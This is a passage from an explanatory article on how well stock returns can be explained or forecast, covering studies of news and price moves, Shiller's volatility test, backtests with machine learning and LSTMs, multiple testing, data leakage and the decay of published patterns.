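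That makes the higher figure sensitive to small errors. With 3,000 shares and 60 months, the noise to subtract would be 50, while an annual Sharpe ratio of 4.8 corresponds to only 1.9 on the same monthly scale. If the true noise were 4% larger than assumed, the excess could account for the whole estimate. The figure of 0.7 is more reliable because it comes from portfolios that a trader could have built at the time, though it does not deduct trading costs.

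Grossman and Stiglitz argue that mispricing survives competition because research costs money. Da and colleagues show that it can persist even if traders have all the price data and the best possible statistical method, because they still can't tell from the data which shares are mispriced. Similarly, a model that forecasts the whole market can learn only part of the signal that exists.

Waiting for statistical proof before trading can widen the gap. Da and colleagues examined a common procedure that limits false discoveries by dropping every alpha without strong enough evidence. If alphas are weak, this leaves almost nothing to trade. Using every estimate, with small bets on the uncertain ones, does better, because many bets that are each only slightly better than a coin toss can still add up. The limit applies to slower strategies of this kind, not to traders who turn over much of their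 portfolio every day and can learn from many more independent bets each year.

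## Tracing past price moves to their causes

Someone explaining a day's return afterwards can use information that a forecaster did not have, such as that day's news and the prices of other shares. Even so, well over half of the daily movement of a typical share has no identified cause.

Most studies of this kind report a same-period R², the share of the variance in returns accounted for by inputs from the same day or month.

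### Market, industry and company news

In *R²*, Roll (1988) compared the returns of large US stocks with broad economic influences and with the returns of other companies in the same industry. Together, these explained on average only about 35% of the variance in a stock's monthly returns and 20% in its daily returns. The share varied little with firm size or industry.

Roll then removed all dates around reports about the company in the financial press, and the R² hardly improved. It should have risen more if news had caused much of the remaining movement. For example, if market and industry account for 20 of 100 units of variance and company news for another 40, removing the news raises the R² from 20% to 33% (20 out of 60). The news dates did matter for extreme returns, because the kurtosis, which measures how common such returns are, was quite different without those dates.

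The figure for market and industry has changed little. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) found that the two explained 25.3% of the daily variance of S&P 500 shares in the first seven months of 2026. But to use this relation, a forecaster would first have to predict the market and the industry, just as they would have to predict the price of oil to forecast airline shares from it.

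### News about the economy

Moves in the market as a whole are also hard to explain. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) tried to explain them with news about dividends, industrial production, the money supply, interest rates, inflation and market volatility. Because investors already expect some changes in these series, they counted as news only the part of each that past data did not predict. They found it difficult to explain more than a third of the variance of market returns this way.

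Cutler and colleagues also looked at political and world events, in case the economic series missed something important. The market fell by 4.4% after the attack on Pearl Harbor and by 2.8% on the day of President Kennedy's assassination. Both falls were large, but much smaller than the fall of more than 20% on 19 October 1987, which the press attributed to worries about the dollar and the trade deficit. The New York Times reported "no basic reason" for a 6.7% fall in September 1946. Cutler and colleagues concluded that many of the largest moves came on days when they could identify no major news.

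The economist Bradford Cornell later repeated the exercise with data that included the 2008 financial crisis. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, he found that large moves had, if anything, become harder to connect to economic news, despite much better information technology.

### Reading the news more closely

Counting news reports is a crude way to measure information, because an article announcing a merger counts the same as one listing the day's most traded shares. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Information, trading, and volatility*, used textual analysis to identify news that contained information about a company's value. This news accounted for 49.6% of stock-specific volatility overnight, but only 12.4% during trading hours. Roll's weak result for news therefore came partly from how he measured news, although most stock-specific movement during the trading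 day still had no identified cause.

Language models can extract more from the same documents. The usual explanation for a share's reaction to its earnings report is the earnings surprise, the difference between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts. It explains only about 5% of same-day moves, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) used AI systems to extract signals from earnings call transcripts. The best systems achieved an R² of almost 20%, compared with 8% for standard benchmarks. The test was in real time, so the models could not have learned the outcomes during training.

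The share is smaller for a broader set of documents. *Accounting for News* (Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi, 2026) studied 466,000 filings from 2014 to 2023 on Form 8-K, which US companies use to report important events. A language model trained only on earlier text turned each filing into a list of numbers, and a linear model related these numbers to returns. On the first day investors could react, the text accounted for 5.5% of the variance of returns, measured after subtracting the market's return. A richer model might account for more of the variance using the same filings.

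Dehkordi and colleagues got an even lower figure because they included days without news. They added inputs one step at a time, following Kelly, Su and Zhang (2026) in *Explaining Realized Returns*. After they removed the effects of the market and industry, their own language model's reading of the day's news explained 0.25% of the remaining variance, and a commercial model's reading explained 0.82%.

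They then also showed the commercial model the day's price move and asked it to judge how the news related to the move. The R² rose to 15.8%, but this is not a forecast. Someone who knows that a share rose can pick out the good news from a mixed set of articles and call it the cause. If the share had fallen, they could have picked out the bad news instead.

### From explanation to forecast

An input can explain 30% of price moves on the day they happen without forecasting any of them. If a company reports good earnings at 8 a.m. and its share price opens 5% higher, the report explains the rise, but a trader who buys at the open has missed that rise.

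This is close to what Dehkordi and colleagues found when they split each day's return at the open. Three commercial models processed the news at 9:15 a.m., 15 minutes before regular trading began. Across shares, the rank correlation between the models' outputs and overnight price moves was 0.074 to 0.077, while the correlation with moves from the open to the close was about zero. Even the overnight correlation partly reflects price changes from premarket trading before the models processed the news.

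*Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger collection of articles. The study used a small classifier, trained to copy a language model, to label millions of articles about US companies. The price moves that matched the news came overwhelmingly before and at publication.

A little predictability does remain. Wang and colleagues found that returns over the next week extended the part of the move that the filing text explained by about a tenth. If the next week's return varies about as much as the return on the day of the filing, the text forecasts

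$$0.1^2 \times 5.5\% = 0.055\%$$

of its variance, a hundredth of what it explains on the day. The signal is still worth something across many companies. From 2017 to 2023, sorting shares by the text's contribution gave a difference of 0.39 percentage points in the next week's returns, and the effect was strongest among small companies.

### Shiller's excess-volatility test

Robert Shiller took another approach in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to Be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981). Instead of looking for the news behind each move, he waited to see which dividends followed. With the benefit of hindsight, the value of the market in year $t$ is the sum of all later dividends, discounted at a constant rate $r$:

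$$P^*_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{D_{t+k}}{(1+r)^k}$$

If the price $P_t$ is the best available forecast of this value, then $P^*_t = P_t + u_t$, where the forecast error $u_t$ is uncorrelated with the price. Otherwise investors could use the price itself to improve the forecast. It follows that

$$\text{Var}(P^*) = \text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(u)$$

so prices should vary less than the value they forecast.

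Shiller calculated both for the S&P index from 1871 to 1979, after removing inflation and long-run growth. He did not know the dividends after 1979, so he used the average price as a stand-in for their value. The standard deviation was about 50 for prices and 9 for the value based on actual dividends, so prices varied more than five times as much, when they should have varied less. For the Dow Jones index, the ratio was about 13.

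One reply is that the discount rate isn't constant. Suppose the market pays a dividend of 4 dollars next year, dividends grow by 2% a year and investors require a return of 6%. The price is

$$\frac{4}{0.06 - 0.02} = 100 \text{ dollars}$$

If investors start to require a 7% return, the price falls to 80 dollars, although expected dividends have not changed. Shiller had considered this reply. He calculated that, to explain the price moves, the required return after inflation would need a standard deviation of more than 4 percentage points around an average of 4.8%. It would often be close to zero or near 10%, which he thought was too much variation. But the required return includes a risk premium that nobody can observe directly, so swings this large are hard to rule out. The dispute is another case of the joint hypothesis problem.

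Other economists objected to the statistics. Allan Kleidon pointed out in 1986 that prices can fail the test even when every one is correct. If dividends follow a random walk, the right price moves in proportion to the latest dividend. The value based on hindsight averages many later dividends, which makes it smoother, so over a single century it can easily vary less than the price. The inequality holds across many possible histories, but Shiller had data from only one. Removing a trend makes the problem worse, as it did for the false cycles in random walks.

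In the same year, Terry Marsh and Robert Merton argued that company managers deliberately smooth dividends. If managers raise dividends only gradually after share prices have risen, dividends will look like an average of past prices, and the inequality can reverse.

These objections considerably weaken Shiller's figure of five to thirteen times. But in later tests that allowed for wandering dividends, prices still moved more than dividends could explain, though by a smaller margin. In US data, a high market price relative to dividends has also tended to be followed by low returns more than by fast dividend growth. For individual companies, earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that news about cash flows is the main cause of price moves, which fits Samuelson's idea that the market prices companies better relative to each other than as a whole.

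Excess volatility would make long-term returns somewhat predictable but would hardly help forecast daily returns. If the market is 20% too expensive and half the gap closes over five years, the correction lowers returns by about 2 percentage points a year. That is less than 0.01% a day, compared with typical daily moves of about 1%.

### Jumps without news

Some of the clearest cases of unexplained movement last only a minute. Since the 2000s, the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and several colleagues have looked for news around sudden price jumps. In *Stock price jumps* (2008), they matched 93,698 news items to price records for about 900 shares and found that news explained neither how often prices jumped nor how far.

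*The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) defined a jump as a price move at least four times the recent typical size. Each share had seven or eight jumps a day, but only one news item every three days. With about 22 jumps for each news item, news would explain fewer than 5% of jumps even if every item had caused one. A later study, *Riding Wavelets* (2024), found news within three minutes of about 4.3% of jumps.

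Bouchaud and colleagues suspect that most jumps come from trading itself. Only a limited number of shares are on offer near the current price. Suppose there are usually 10,000 within 0.1% of that price, but sellers have withdrawn all but 200. An ordinary order to buy 500 shares will then use up those 200 and push the price up to the next offer. The 2008 study found no sign that unusually large trades caused the jumps, which fits this explanation.

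Volatility also fades faster after jumps with news than after jumps without it. The extra volatility falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after a jump with news, where $t$ is the time since the jump, and more like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after a jump without news. At these rates, the extra volatility 100 minutes after a jump is 1% of its one-minute level if there was news and 10% if there wasn't. This difference suggests that the jumps without news are not simply responses to news that the researchers missed.

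The news data have gaps. *Riding Wavelets* acknowledges that its news label misses some events that affect many companies at once. For example, an announcement by OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, can move many companies' shares without appearing in any of their news feeds. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies that concluded, contrary to Bouchaud, that jumps tend to follow soon after news.

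Part of this disagreement comes from how large a move must be to count as a jump. In the 2010 study, the number of jumps larger than $s$ times the typical move fell in proportion to $s^{-4}$ without news and $s^{-2.7}$ with news. The share of jumps with news therefore rises with size, and they would outnumber those without news above about $s = 60$, far beyond the range of the data. These figures imply that news accounts for about 3% of jumps above four times the typical move, 7% above eight times and 19% above twenty times. A study that counts only the largest jumps will therefore link a larger share of them to news, but by these figures most would still have none.

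Bouchaud is cautious about the cause. In *Why do prices jump?* (2026), he writes that after years of investigation "we still aren't sure".

### Hidden information or trading pressure

The unexplained movement could come from data the researchers lacked, such as private information. It could also come from trading unrelated to a company's value. If a fund sells shares only because its clients want their money back, the price should fall and later recover, whereas it should stay down if the fund sells because it knows the company's orders are weak.

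By this test, trading pressure causes some of the movement. In *Does Public Financial News Resolve Asymmetric Information?*, Tetlock (2009) found that returns on days with news reversed 38% less over the next ten days than returns on days without news. Wang and colleagues also found that moves on days without news partly reversed. Such results need a comparison group, however. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found apparent widespread reversals after news, but these disappeared when they subtracted a drift that occurred with or without news.

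*What moves stock prices?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea to divide up all the variance in stock returns. Its model estimates how unexpected changes in market returns, buying pressure and the stock's own return affect its price over the following weeks. It counts lasting effects as information and temporary ones as noise. Lasting effects that come through trading in the share count as private information, and those that neither trading nor the market explains count as public information about the company.

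| Source of movement | Share of return variance |
|---|---|
| Public information about the company | 37% |
| Noise (temporary mispricing) | 31% |
| Private information about the company | 24% |
| Information about the whole market | 8% |

The 37% estimate comes from prices and trades, without matching them to news reports, so it does not contradict the much smaller percentages that language models can trace to documents. The estimate also depends on the assumption that private information reaches prices only through trading.

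"Noise" here means temporary mispricing, which a forecaster could in principle predict. Suppose each day's pricing error is independent and disappears the next day. The daily change in the error then has twice the variance of the error. If that change accounts for 31% of the variance of returns, successive returns have a correlation of −0.155, and yesterday's return alone explains about 2.4% of the variance of today's. For large companies' shares, the correlation is usually much closer to zero, so most of this mispricing must last longer than a day, which makes it harder to detect.

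A natural experiment shows how much price movement depends on trading. In the second half of 1968, the New York Stock Exchange closed on many Wednesdays to catch up on paperwork, while companies and governments continued to produce news. Kenneth French and Richard Roll found in 1986 that the variance of returns from Tuesday's close to Thursday's was only slightly larger than for one ordinary day. If public news were the main source of movement, the variance would have been about twice as large. Private information could still be the main source, because investors have less reason to gather it on a day when they cannot trade on it.

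Companies' later earnings provide a more direct test. *Does Greater Firm-Specific Return Variation Mean More or Less Informed Stock Pricing?* found that the returns of companies with a low R² in Roll's sense were more closely related to their future earnings, which suggests that their unexplained returns contain real information. But records of individual trades suggest that private information is less common in such shares, so a low R² is not a reliable sign of it.

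Wang and colleagues provide evidence for both explanations. The part of the filing-day price move that the text did not explain neither continued nor reversed over the next week. This is consistent with hidden information, but also with mispricing that lasts for years. The unexplained part accounted for 72% of the relation between the day's move and sales growth over the next year, so much of it must reflect real information about the company. But it also made up 94.5% of the move's variance. Per unit of variance, the explained part was nearly seven times as closely related to later sales growth, so the unexplained part probably also includes a good deal of movement that had little to do with the company's business.

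## Forecasts of stock returns tested on past data

A backtest measures how well a model forecasts returns, which is harder than explaining past price moves. The researcher picks a past date, fits a model to the data available then, forecasts the next return, and repeats the process for the next date. For the US stock market as a whole, most forecasts made this way are less accurate than using the historical average return as the forecast. For single stocks, the best forecasts explain about 0.4% of the variance of monthly returns, which can still be profitable across thousands of stocks.

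### The whole market

By the early 2000s, academic researchers had proposed more than a dozen predictors of the stock market's excess return, and most readers of their studies believed that it could be predicted. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested all the predictors with the same method and newer data. They based each forecast on a regression on all earlier years, starting once they had 20 years of data. The longest records began in 1872.

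The table shows results for annual returns. Welch and Goyal adjusted the scores for the number of coefficients.

| Predictor | R² on the fitted data | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to price | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings relative to price | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Book value relative to market value | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
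| Net issues of new shares | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Shares as a fraction of all new financing | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

Only the last predictor beat the historical average over the whole test, and it did so because of the years around the oil crisis of 1973–75. All six did worse than the average over the final 30 years.

Combining the predictors made the forecasts worse. A regression on nearly all of them had an R² of 13.8% on the fitted data and −139% out of sample. Much of that negative figure comes from the adjustment for the number of coefficients, but even without it the squared error was nearly double the benchmark's. The earliest forecasts relied on about a dozen coefficients estimated from 20 annual returns. Welch and Goyal also chose, each year, the combination of predictors that had forecast best up to then, which gave an out-of-sample R² of −22.5%.

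Campbell and Thompson suggested replacing every negative forecast of stocks' return over cash with zero, because no reasonable investor expects stocks to earn less than cash. In Welch and Goyal's monthly data, this raised the out-of-sample R² of many predictors, and five of the more promising ones then had an R² of 0.15% to 0.30%. But the R² of all five was negative over the last 30 years of the data. The best predictor for an investor was the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which was worth an extra 0.14% a month. About half of that gain came from holding more stocks in a period when stocks did well.

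Critics also objected that out-of-sample tests often miss predictors that really work, because the early forecasts rely on little data. Welch and Goyal replied that the forecasts should then have started out poor and improved, but they did well early and badly later. This is good evidence that the relations between the predictors and returns were unstable. It doesn't show whether those relations were flukes from the start or real patterns that stopped working, perhaps because traders had begun to use them.

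In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise on data through 2021, using the 17 original variables and 29 more from 26 later papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even on the data used to fit them, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. The test was lenient because the data included the periods in which the original papers had found the patterns.

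A few variables still did reasonably well. An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, gives individual scores using data to 2020. Accruals, the part of companies' reported earnings not yet received in cash, did best, with an out-of-sample R² of 12% to 17% for annual returns, depending on the version of the test. That implies an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.6, by the formula in the section on trading.

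The t-statistic for accruals was about 3. If all 46 variables were useless and independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them did this well would still be about 12%. The true chance is probably higher, since researchers also tried an unknown number of other variables and never published them.

### Thousands of stocks at once

Individual stocks provide far more data. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly excess returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. They used 94 characteristics of each stock as inputs, such as the company's size, its recent returns and how heavily its shares traded. They also multiplied each characteristic by each of eight economy-wide variables and added the company's industry, which brought the total to more than 900 inputs.

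They first fitted the models to 18 years of data and used the next 12 years to choose settings, such as how strongly to shrink the estimates. They tested the models on the last 30 years, from 1987 to 2016, refitting them once a year as new data became available.

| Method | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on all inputs | −3.46% |
| Linear regression on three inputs | 0.16% |
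| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.33% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |
| Neural network with five hidden layers | 0.36% |

The three inputs in the small regression were size, past returns, and book value relative to market value. The large regression had far more observations than Welch and Goyal's but did badly for the same reason.

These scores use a different benchmark from the one in earlier sections. Gu, Kelly and Xiu compared each model with a forecast of zero, because the historical average of a single stock is so noisy that it is easy to beat. Using it would have added about three percentage points to every score. But a benchmark of zero gives a model some credit for knowing that stocks tend to rise. If a stock earns an average of 0.8% a month above cash and has a monthly volatility of 15%, always forecasting 0.8% gives an R² of

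$$\frac{0.8^2}{15^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 0.28\%$$

The networks' portfolio results don't have this problem. Each month, Gu, Kelly and Xiu ranked all stocks by their forecasts, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth. (Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, which makes money if the price falls.) The gains and losses from a general rise in the market then roughly cancel out. With a four-layer network, the portfolio earned an average of about 2.3% a month and had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the same strategy based on the three-input regression.

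### Why so small an R² can pay

Suppose there are 3,000 stocks with a monthly volatility of 15%, and a model explains 0.4% of the variance of their returns. The standard deviation of the signal is then

$$15\% \times \sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.95\%$$

If the forecasts are normally distributed, the top tenth lie on average 1.75 standard deviations above the middle, and the bottom tenth the same distance below. The difference in expected returns between the two groups is therefore about 3.3% a month. For any one stock this hardly matters beside a typical swing of 15%. But each group has 300 stocks, and if their noise is independent, the noise in the difference between the groups is only

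$$15\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{300}} \approx 1.2\%$$

That would give a Sharpe ratio of 2.7 a month, or more than 9 a year.

The actual ratio was 1.35 because the noise is not independent across stocks. The portfolio's volatility was 5.8% a month, almost five times that in the example. If the model predicts high returns for banks and low returns for technology companies, a bad month for banks hurts many of the purchases at once, and holding more banks does not reduce that risk. Weighting stocks by market value also explains some of the difference, because it concentrates the portfolio in fewer companies.

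When Gu, Kelly and Xiu gave every stock the same weight, the Sharpe ratio rose to 2.45. Small companies have much more influence in such a portfolio, and their shares are harder to trade. An investor who buys a million dollars' worth of a tiny company's shares may push the price up by more than the forecast gain. Shorting these shares can also be expensive or impossible, because few holders are willing to lend them.

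Trading costs reduce the returns in either case. Welch and Goyal cite a conservative estimate that an institution in the early 1990s paid 0.38% to buy and later sell a large company's shares. If a strategy replaces half of its long positions and half of its short positions every month, trading at that rate takes 0.38 percentage points from the 2.3% monthly return. If small companies' shares cost 2% to buy and sell, the same amount of trading would take 2 percentage points, leaving a monthly return of about 0.3%.

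The forecasts also had some success with large companies. For the 1,000 largest stocks, the three-layer network's R² was 0.70%, higher than for the full sample. Part of the difference arises because R² was measured against a forecast of zero, and the average gain is a bigger share of the movement in less volatile stocks.

### How certain the Sharpe ratios are

An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 30 years of returns has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. If the measured ratio is 1.35, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.7. This calculation treats the forecasts as fixed, but with a different training sample, the network would have made different forecasts and chosen a different portfolio.

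In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) developed a way to allow for this. They estimate the Sharpe ratio that a portfolio rule would have if it used the true signal. For example, an investor who holds an amount of the market equal to the forecast return $g$ earns $gr$, where $r$ is the actual return. If the true signal is $f$, these earnings average $gf$, whereas using the true signal would have given an average of $f^2$. The difference, $f(g-f)$, is proportional to the forecast's error.

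Now replace $gr$ with $2gr - g^2$. Its average is

$$2gf - g^2 = f^2 - (g-f)^2$$

so only the square of the error remains. If the true signal is 1% and the forecast is 1.2%, the ordinary estimate is 20% too high and the corrected one only 4% too low. Barendse and Cheng apply corrections of this kind to both the average and the variance of a portfolio's return. They also keep the data for fitting the forecasts separate from the data for evaluating them.

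They then returned to Gu, Kelly and Xiu's setting. The Sharpe ratios changed little, but the range of uncertainty around them was sometimes much wider and sometimes narrower. The best portfolios that bought some stocks and shorted others still beat the market by a statistically significant margin. No strategy for moving in and out of the whole market did, with or without the correction. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had reported a ratio of 0.77 for such a strategy and 0.51 for holding the S&P 500 throughout, but the gap was not much larger than the standard error of either figure.

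The correction requires fairly accurate forecasts. If a forecast's error is as large as the signal, the corrected estimate of $f^2$ in the example is zero on average. Errors this large are common when signals are weak. Even a perfect estimate of this ratio would apply only to an investor who knows the true signal. Da and colleagues found that such an investor could earn much more than anyone can with the data available.

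### Daily forecasts with LSTMs

Some of the highest Sharpe ratios in this literature come from daily trading. Fischer and Krauss (2018), in *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, trained LSTMs to predict which S&P 500 stocks would do better than the median stock the next day. From 1992 to 2015, buying the stocks ranked most likely to do so and shorting those ranked least likely earned 0.46% a day before trading costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.8. After 2010, profits net of trading costs fluctuated around zero.

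*Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (Döbelt, 2026) extended the test through 2024. Each of 27 networks was trained on three years of data and then used to trade for one year. The test included companies that later left the stock exchange, because excluding them would have removed many of the worst outcomes.

The basic LSTM received only a stock's last 60 daily returns, so it made the same forecast for a bank and an oil company if their recent returns were identical. Döbelt added economic data and a learned list of numbers for each sector, which let the network respond differently to different sectors. The new version did better than the basic LSTM, a random forest, and holding the market.

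Döbelt traced its forecasts mainly to two patterns that economists had described by the end of the 1990s. One is short-term reversal, in which stocks that have just risen tend to fall back over the next few days. The other is industry momentum, in which industries that have done well continue to do well. The profits also faded, and no year after 2008, with the partial exception of 2020, came close to the returns of the late 1990s. This decline is consistent with traders learning to exploit the patterns, but cheaper and faster trading in general could have had the same effect.

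### The best of many worthless rules

A backtest can show a profit even if the trading rule is worthless. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 rules that all earn nothing on average, and the results are independent. About 25 rules (2.5%) will have a t-statistic above 1.96. About 25 more will have one below −1.96, and the researcher can reverse those to get a total of about 50 apparent successes.

The t-statistic for a rule's average return is its annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. With 20 years of data, a t-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, slightly better than the stock market's. The best of the 1,000 rules will typically have a t-statistic of about 3.2, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.72. With ten years of data, its Sharpe ratio would be about 1.

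Most of these rules fail when tested on new data. If the researcher tests the 25 winners on another 20 years of returns, fewer than one will pass again on average. But this check works only once, because a researcher who adjusts the rules after seeing the new results and tests them again on the same data is fitting them to that data.

The same thing happens when many researchers each test one idea and journals publish the successes. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 factors that published and working papers had proposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others. They argued that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0, and that most findings in this literature are probably false. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by 316 tests would raise the threshold to about 3.8, without accounting for failed tests that nobody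 published.

A higher threshold also rejects real patterns. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 rules work, and their t-statistics average 1.96.

| Threshold | Real rules that pass | Worthless rules that pass | Share of passes that are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 50 | 22 | 31% |
| 3.0 | 15 | 1 | 8% |

The higher threshold makes the list of discoveries much more reliable but leaves out 85 of the 100 real rules. That may be a good tradeoff for a journal, but a trader may do better by making small bets on many uncertain rules, as Da and colleagues found.

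### Information from the future

Using data from after the forecast date can make a forecast seem accurate even without luck. One of Welch and Goyal's predictors was cay, which measures how far people's consumption is from its usual relation to their wealth and income. When the coefficients describing that relation were estimated from the full record, including years after the forecast, cay had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8% for annual returns. The R² fell to −4.3% when Welch and Goyal used only the data available at each date.

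A test can also mislead by using figures before they were published. The figures behind cay come out one to two months late. In a monthly version of the test, the predictor was worth an extra 0.06% a month to an investor who was assumed to have the figures immediately. With a realistic delay of one month, it cost the investor 0.12% a month. A language model can also bring later information into a test if its training data included text from the years it is supposed to forecast.

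Leakage can also come from the way a researcher divides the data. In most of machine learning, it is normal to set aside randomly chosen examples for validation, the stage at which the researcher compares models. With returns over overlapping periods, this can be disastrous. Suppose the model forecasts the return over the next 20 days. The period that starts on Tuesday shares 19 of its 20 days with the period that starts on Monday. If daily returns are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the 20-day return has a variance of $20\sigma^2$, but the difference between Monday's and Tuesday's has a variance of only $2\sigma^2$. Copying Monday's answer for Tuesday therefore gives an R² of

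$$1 - \frac{2\sigma^2}{20\sigma^2} = 90\%$$

on returns that nobody could have forecast. A random split puts Monday in the training data and Tuesday in the validation data again and again. The model need not know the dates, because inputs such as last year's return barely change from one day to the next and so reveal which training examples are close in time.

Everesteer, which tests AI trading agents, measured the effect. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026), the agents had to predict how futures contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days, and were scored on the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. When the validation days were chosen at random, the validation score was more than 0.2 higher than the score on private test data in 26 of 28 runs. That is a large error for this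 kind of forecast, given that the news readings in the previous section had rank correlations of less than 0.08.

Keeping the days in order removed most of the problem. Across 115 runs with chronological validation, the median validation score was 0.009 below the private score. When the instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, so that no 20-day period could belong to both, no run's validation score exceeded its private score by more than 0.049.

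Overlap between training and test data leaks information when returns from the test period are used in training. Döbelt criticizes Fischer and Krauss for a different overlap, in which the inputs for their first test day included 90 daily returns that were also in the training data. This overlap does not leak information, because a real trader would already have known those returns on that day.

### What happens after publication

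If a published pattern stops working, it may have been a fluke, or traders may have begun exploiting it after reading the paper. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used the delay between research and publication to separate the two explanations. They studied 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict differences in returns between stocks. For each variable, they measured the profit from buying the stocks it predicted would do better and shorting the others in three periods: the years the original paper had studied, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

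In the middle period, the data were new but few traders knew about the pattern, so a fall in returns should come mostly from flukes and from researchers reporting whatever looked best in their sample. Returns fell by 26%. After publication they were 58% below their original level, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to traders acting on the research. A pattern that earned 6% a year in the original study would therefore earn about 4.4% in the middle period and 2.5% after publication.

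The 26% probably overstates the effect of flukes, because papers circulate for years before journals publish them and some traders would have read the drafts. The split also assumes that nothing else, such as cheaper trading, reduced returns over time.

Other results also suggest that traders contributed to the decline. Returns fell less in stocks that are risky or costly to trade, where competition should be weaker. After publication, a pattern's returns also became more closely correlated with those of other published patterns, as they would if the same funds were trading on all of them. McLean and Pontiff also found that the patterns with the highest original returns declined the most. This is weaker evidence, because high returns attract more traders but are also more likely to be partly due to luck.

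How much of the remaining 2.5% return an investor keeps depends on how often the strategy trades. Buying and selling a position costs 0.38%, so replacing every position once a year on both sides would cost about 0.8% a year and leave 1.7%. Replacing half the positions every month would cost about 4.6% a year, so the strategy would lose money even though the pattern is real.

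## Whether very large models find patterns that small ones miss

In Welch and Goyal's tests, adding predictors made forecasts of the market worse, which supports the traditional advice to keep models small. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) quotes a textbook version of that advice and notes that it conflicts with the use of enormous models in modern machine learning. Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024) that market forecasts keep improving as a model grows, even when it has a thousand times more coefficients than months of data. Several critics think their model is only a complicated way of averaging recent returns.

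### Twelve months of data

Each month, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou fitted a new model to the last 12 monthly returns of the US stock market. They started with 15 inputs, 14 of Welch and Goyal's predictors plus the latest market return, and turned them into up to 12,000 random features. They invested in proportion to the forecast, so a forecast of 2% meant holding twice as much in stocks as a forecast of 1%, and a negative forecast meant selling the market short.

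Results improved with the number of features. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reproduced the largest version and got the same annual information ratio, 0.296, with a t-statistic of 2.8. The information ratio resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only the return that market exposure doesn't explain.

The argument for large models is that they can more closely approximate the true relation between the predictors and returns, which is unknown and probably nonlinear. A small model leaves out most of this relation. Shrinking a large model's coefficients keeps the estimation error under control. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also noticed that the strategy tended to reduce its stock holdings before recessions, which they interpreted as something the model had learned.

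The result is surprising because the training period is only 12 months. The ratio of dividends to prices, for example, usually changes little in a year, so the data contain almost no evidence about how returns differ between high and low ratios.

### How random features work

To make a pair of random features, a computer draws a random weight for each input, multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. It then doubles the sum, and the sine and cosine of that number are the two features. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and −1, with weights 0.3 and 0.8. The weighted sum is −0.65, which doubles to −1.3, so the features are −0.96 and 0.27. Repeating this 6,000 times with new weights gives 12,000 features.

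The random weights stay fixed, and training fits only the coefficients on the features. The model is similar to a neural network with one hidden layer in which only the output layer is trained. It can represent complicated curves, but fitting it is an ordinary linear problem.

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients $b_j$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big(r_{t+1} - \sum_j b_j s_{j,t}\Big)^2 + z\sum_j b_j^2$$

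where $s_{j,t}$ is feature $j$ in month $t$, $T$ is the number of months and $z$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many choices fit the data perfectly. As the penalty approaches zero, ridge regression picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Statisticians call this limit "ridgeless" regression.

Suppose a model is trained on a single month, with a return of 2% and two features that both equal 1. Coefficients of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, but 1 and 1 also do and have the smallest sum of squares. With 100 such features, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares has coefficients of 0.02. If each feature in an unrelated month is randomly 1 or −1, the larger model's forecast is typically 0.2% away from zero, compared with 1.4% for the model with two features.

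### Double descent

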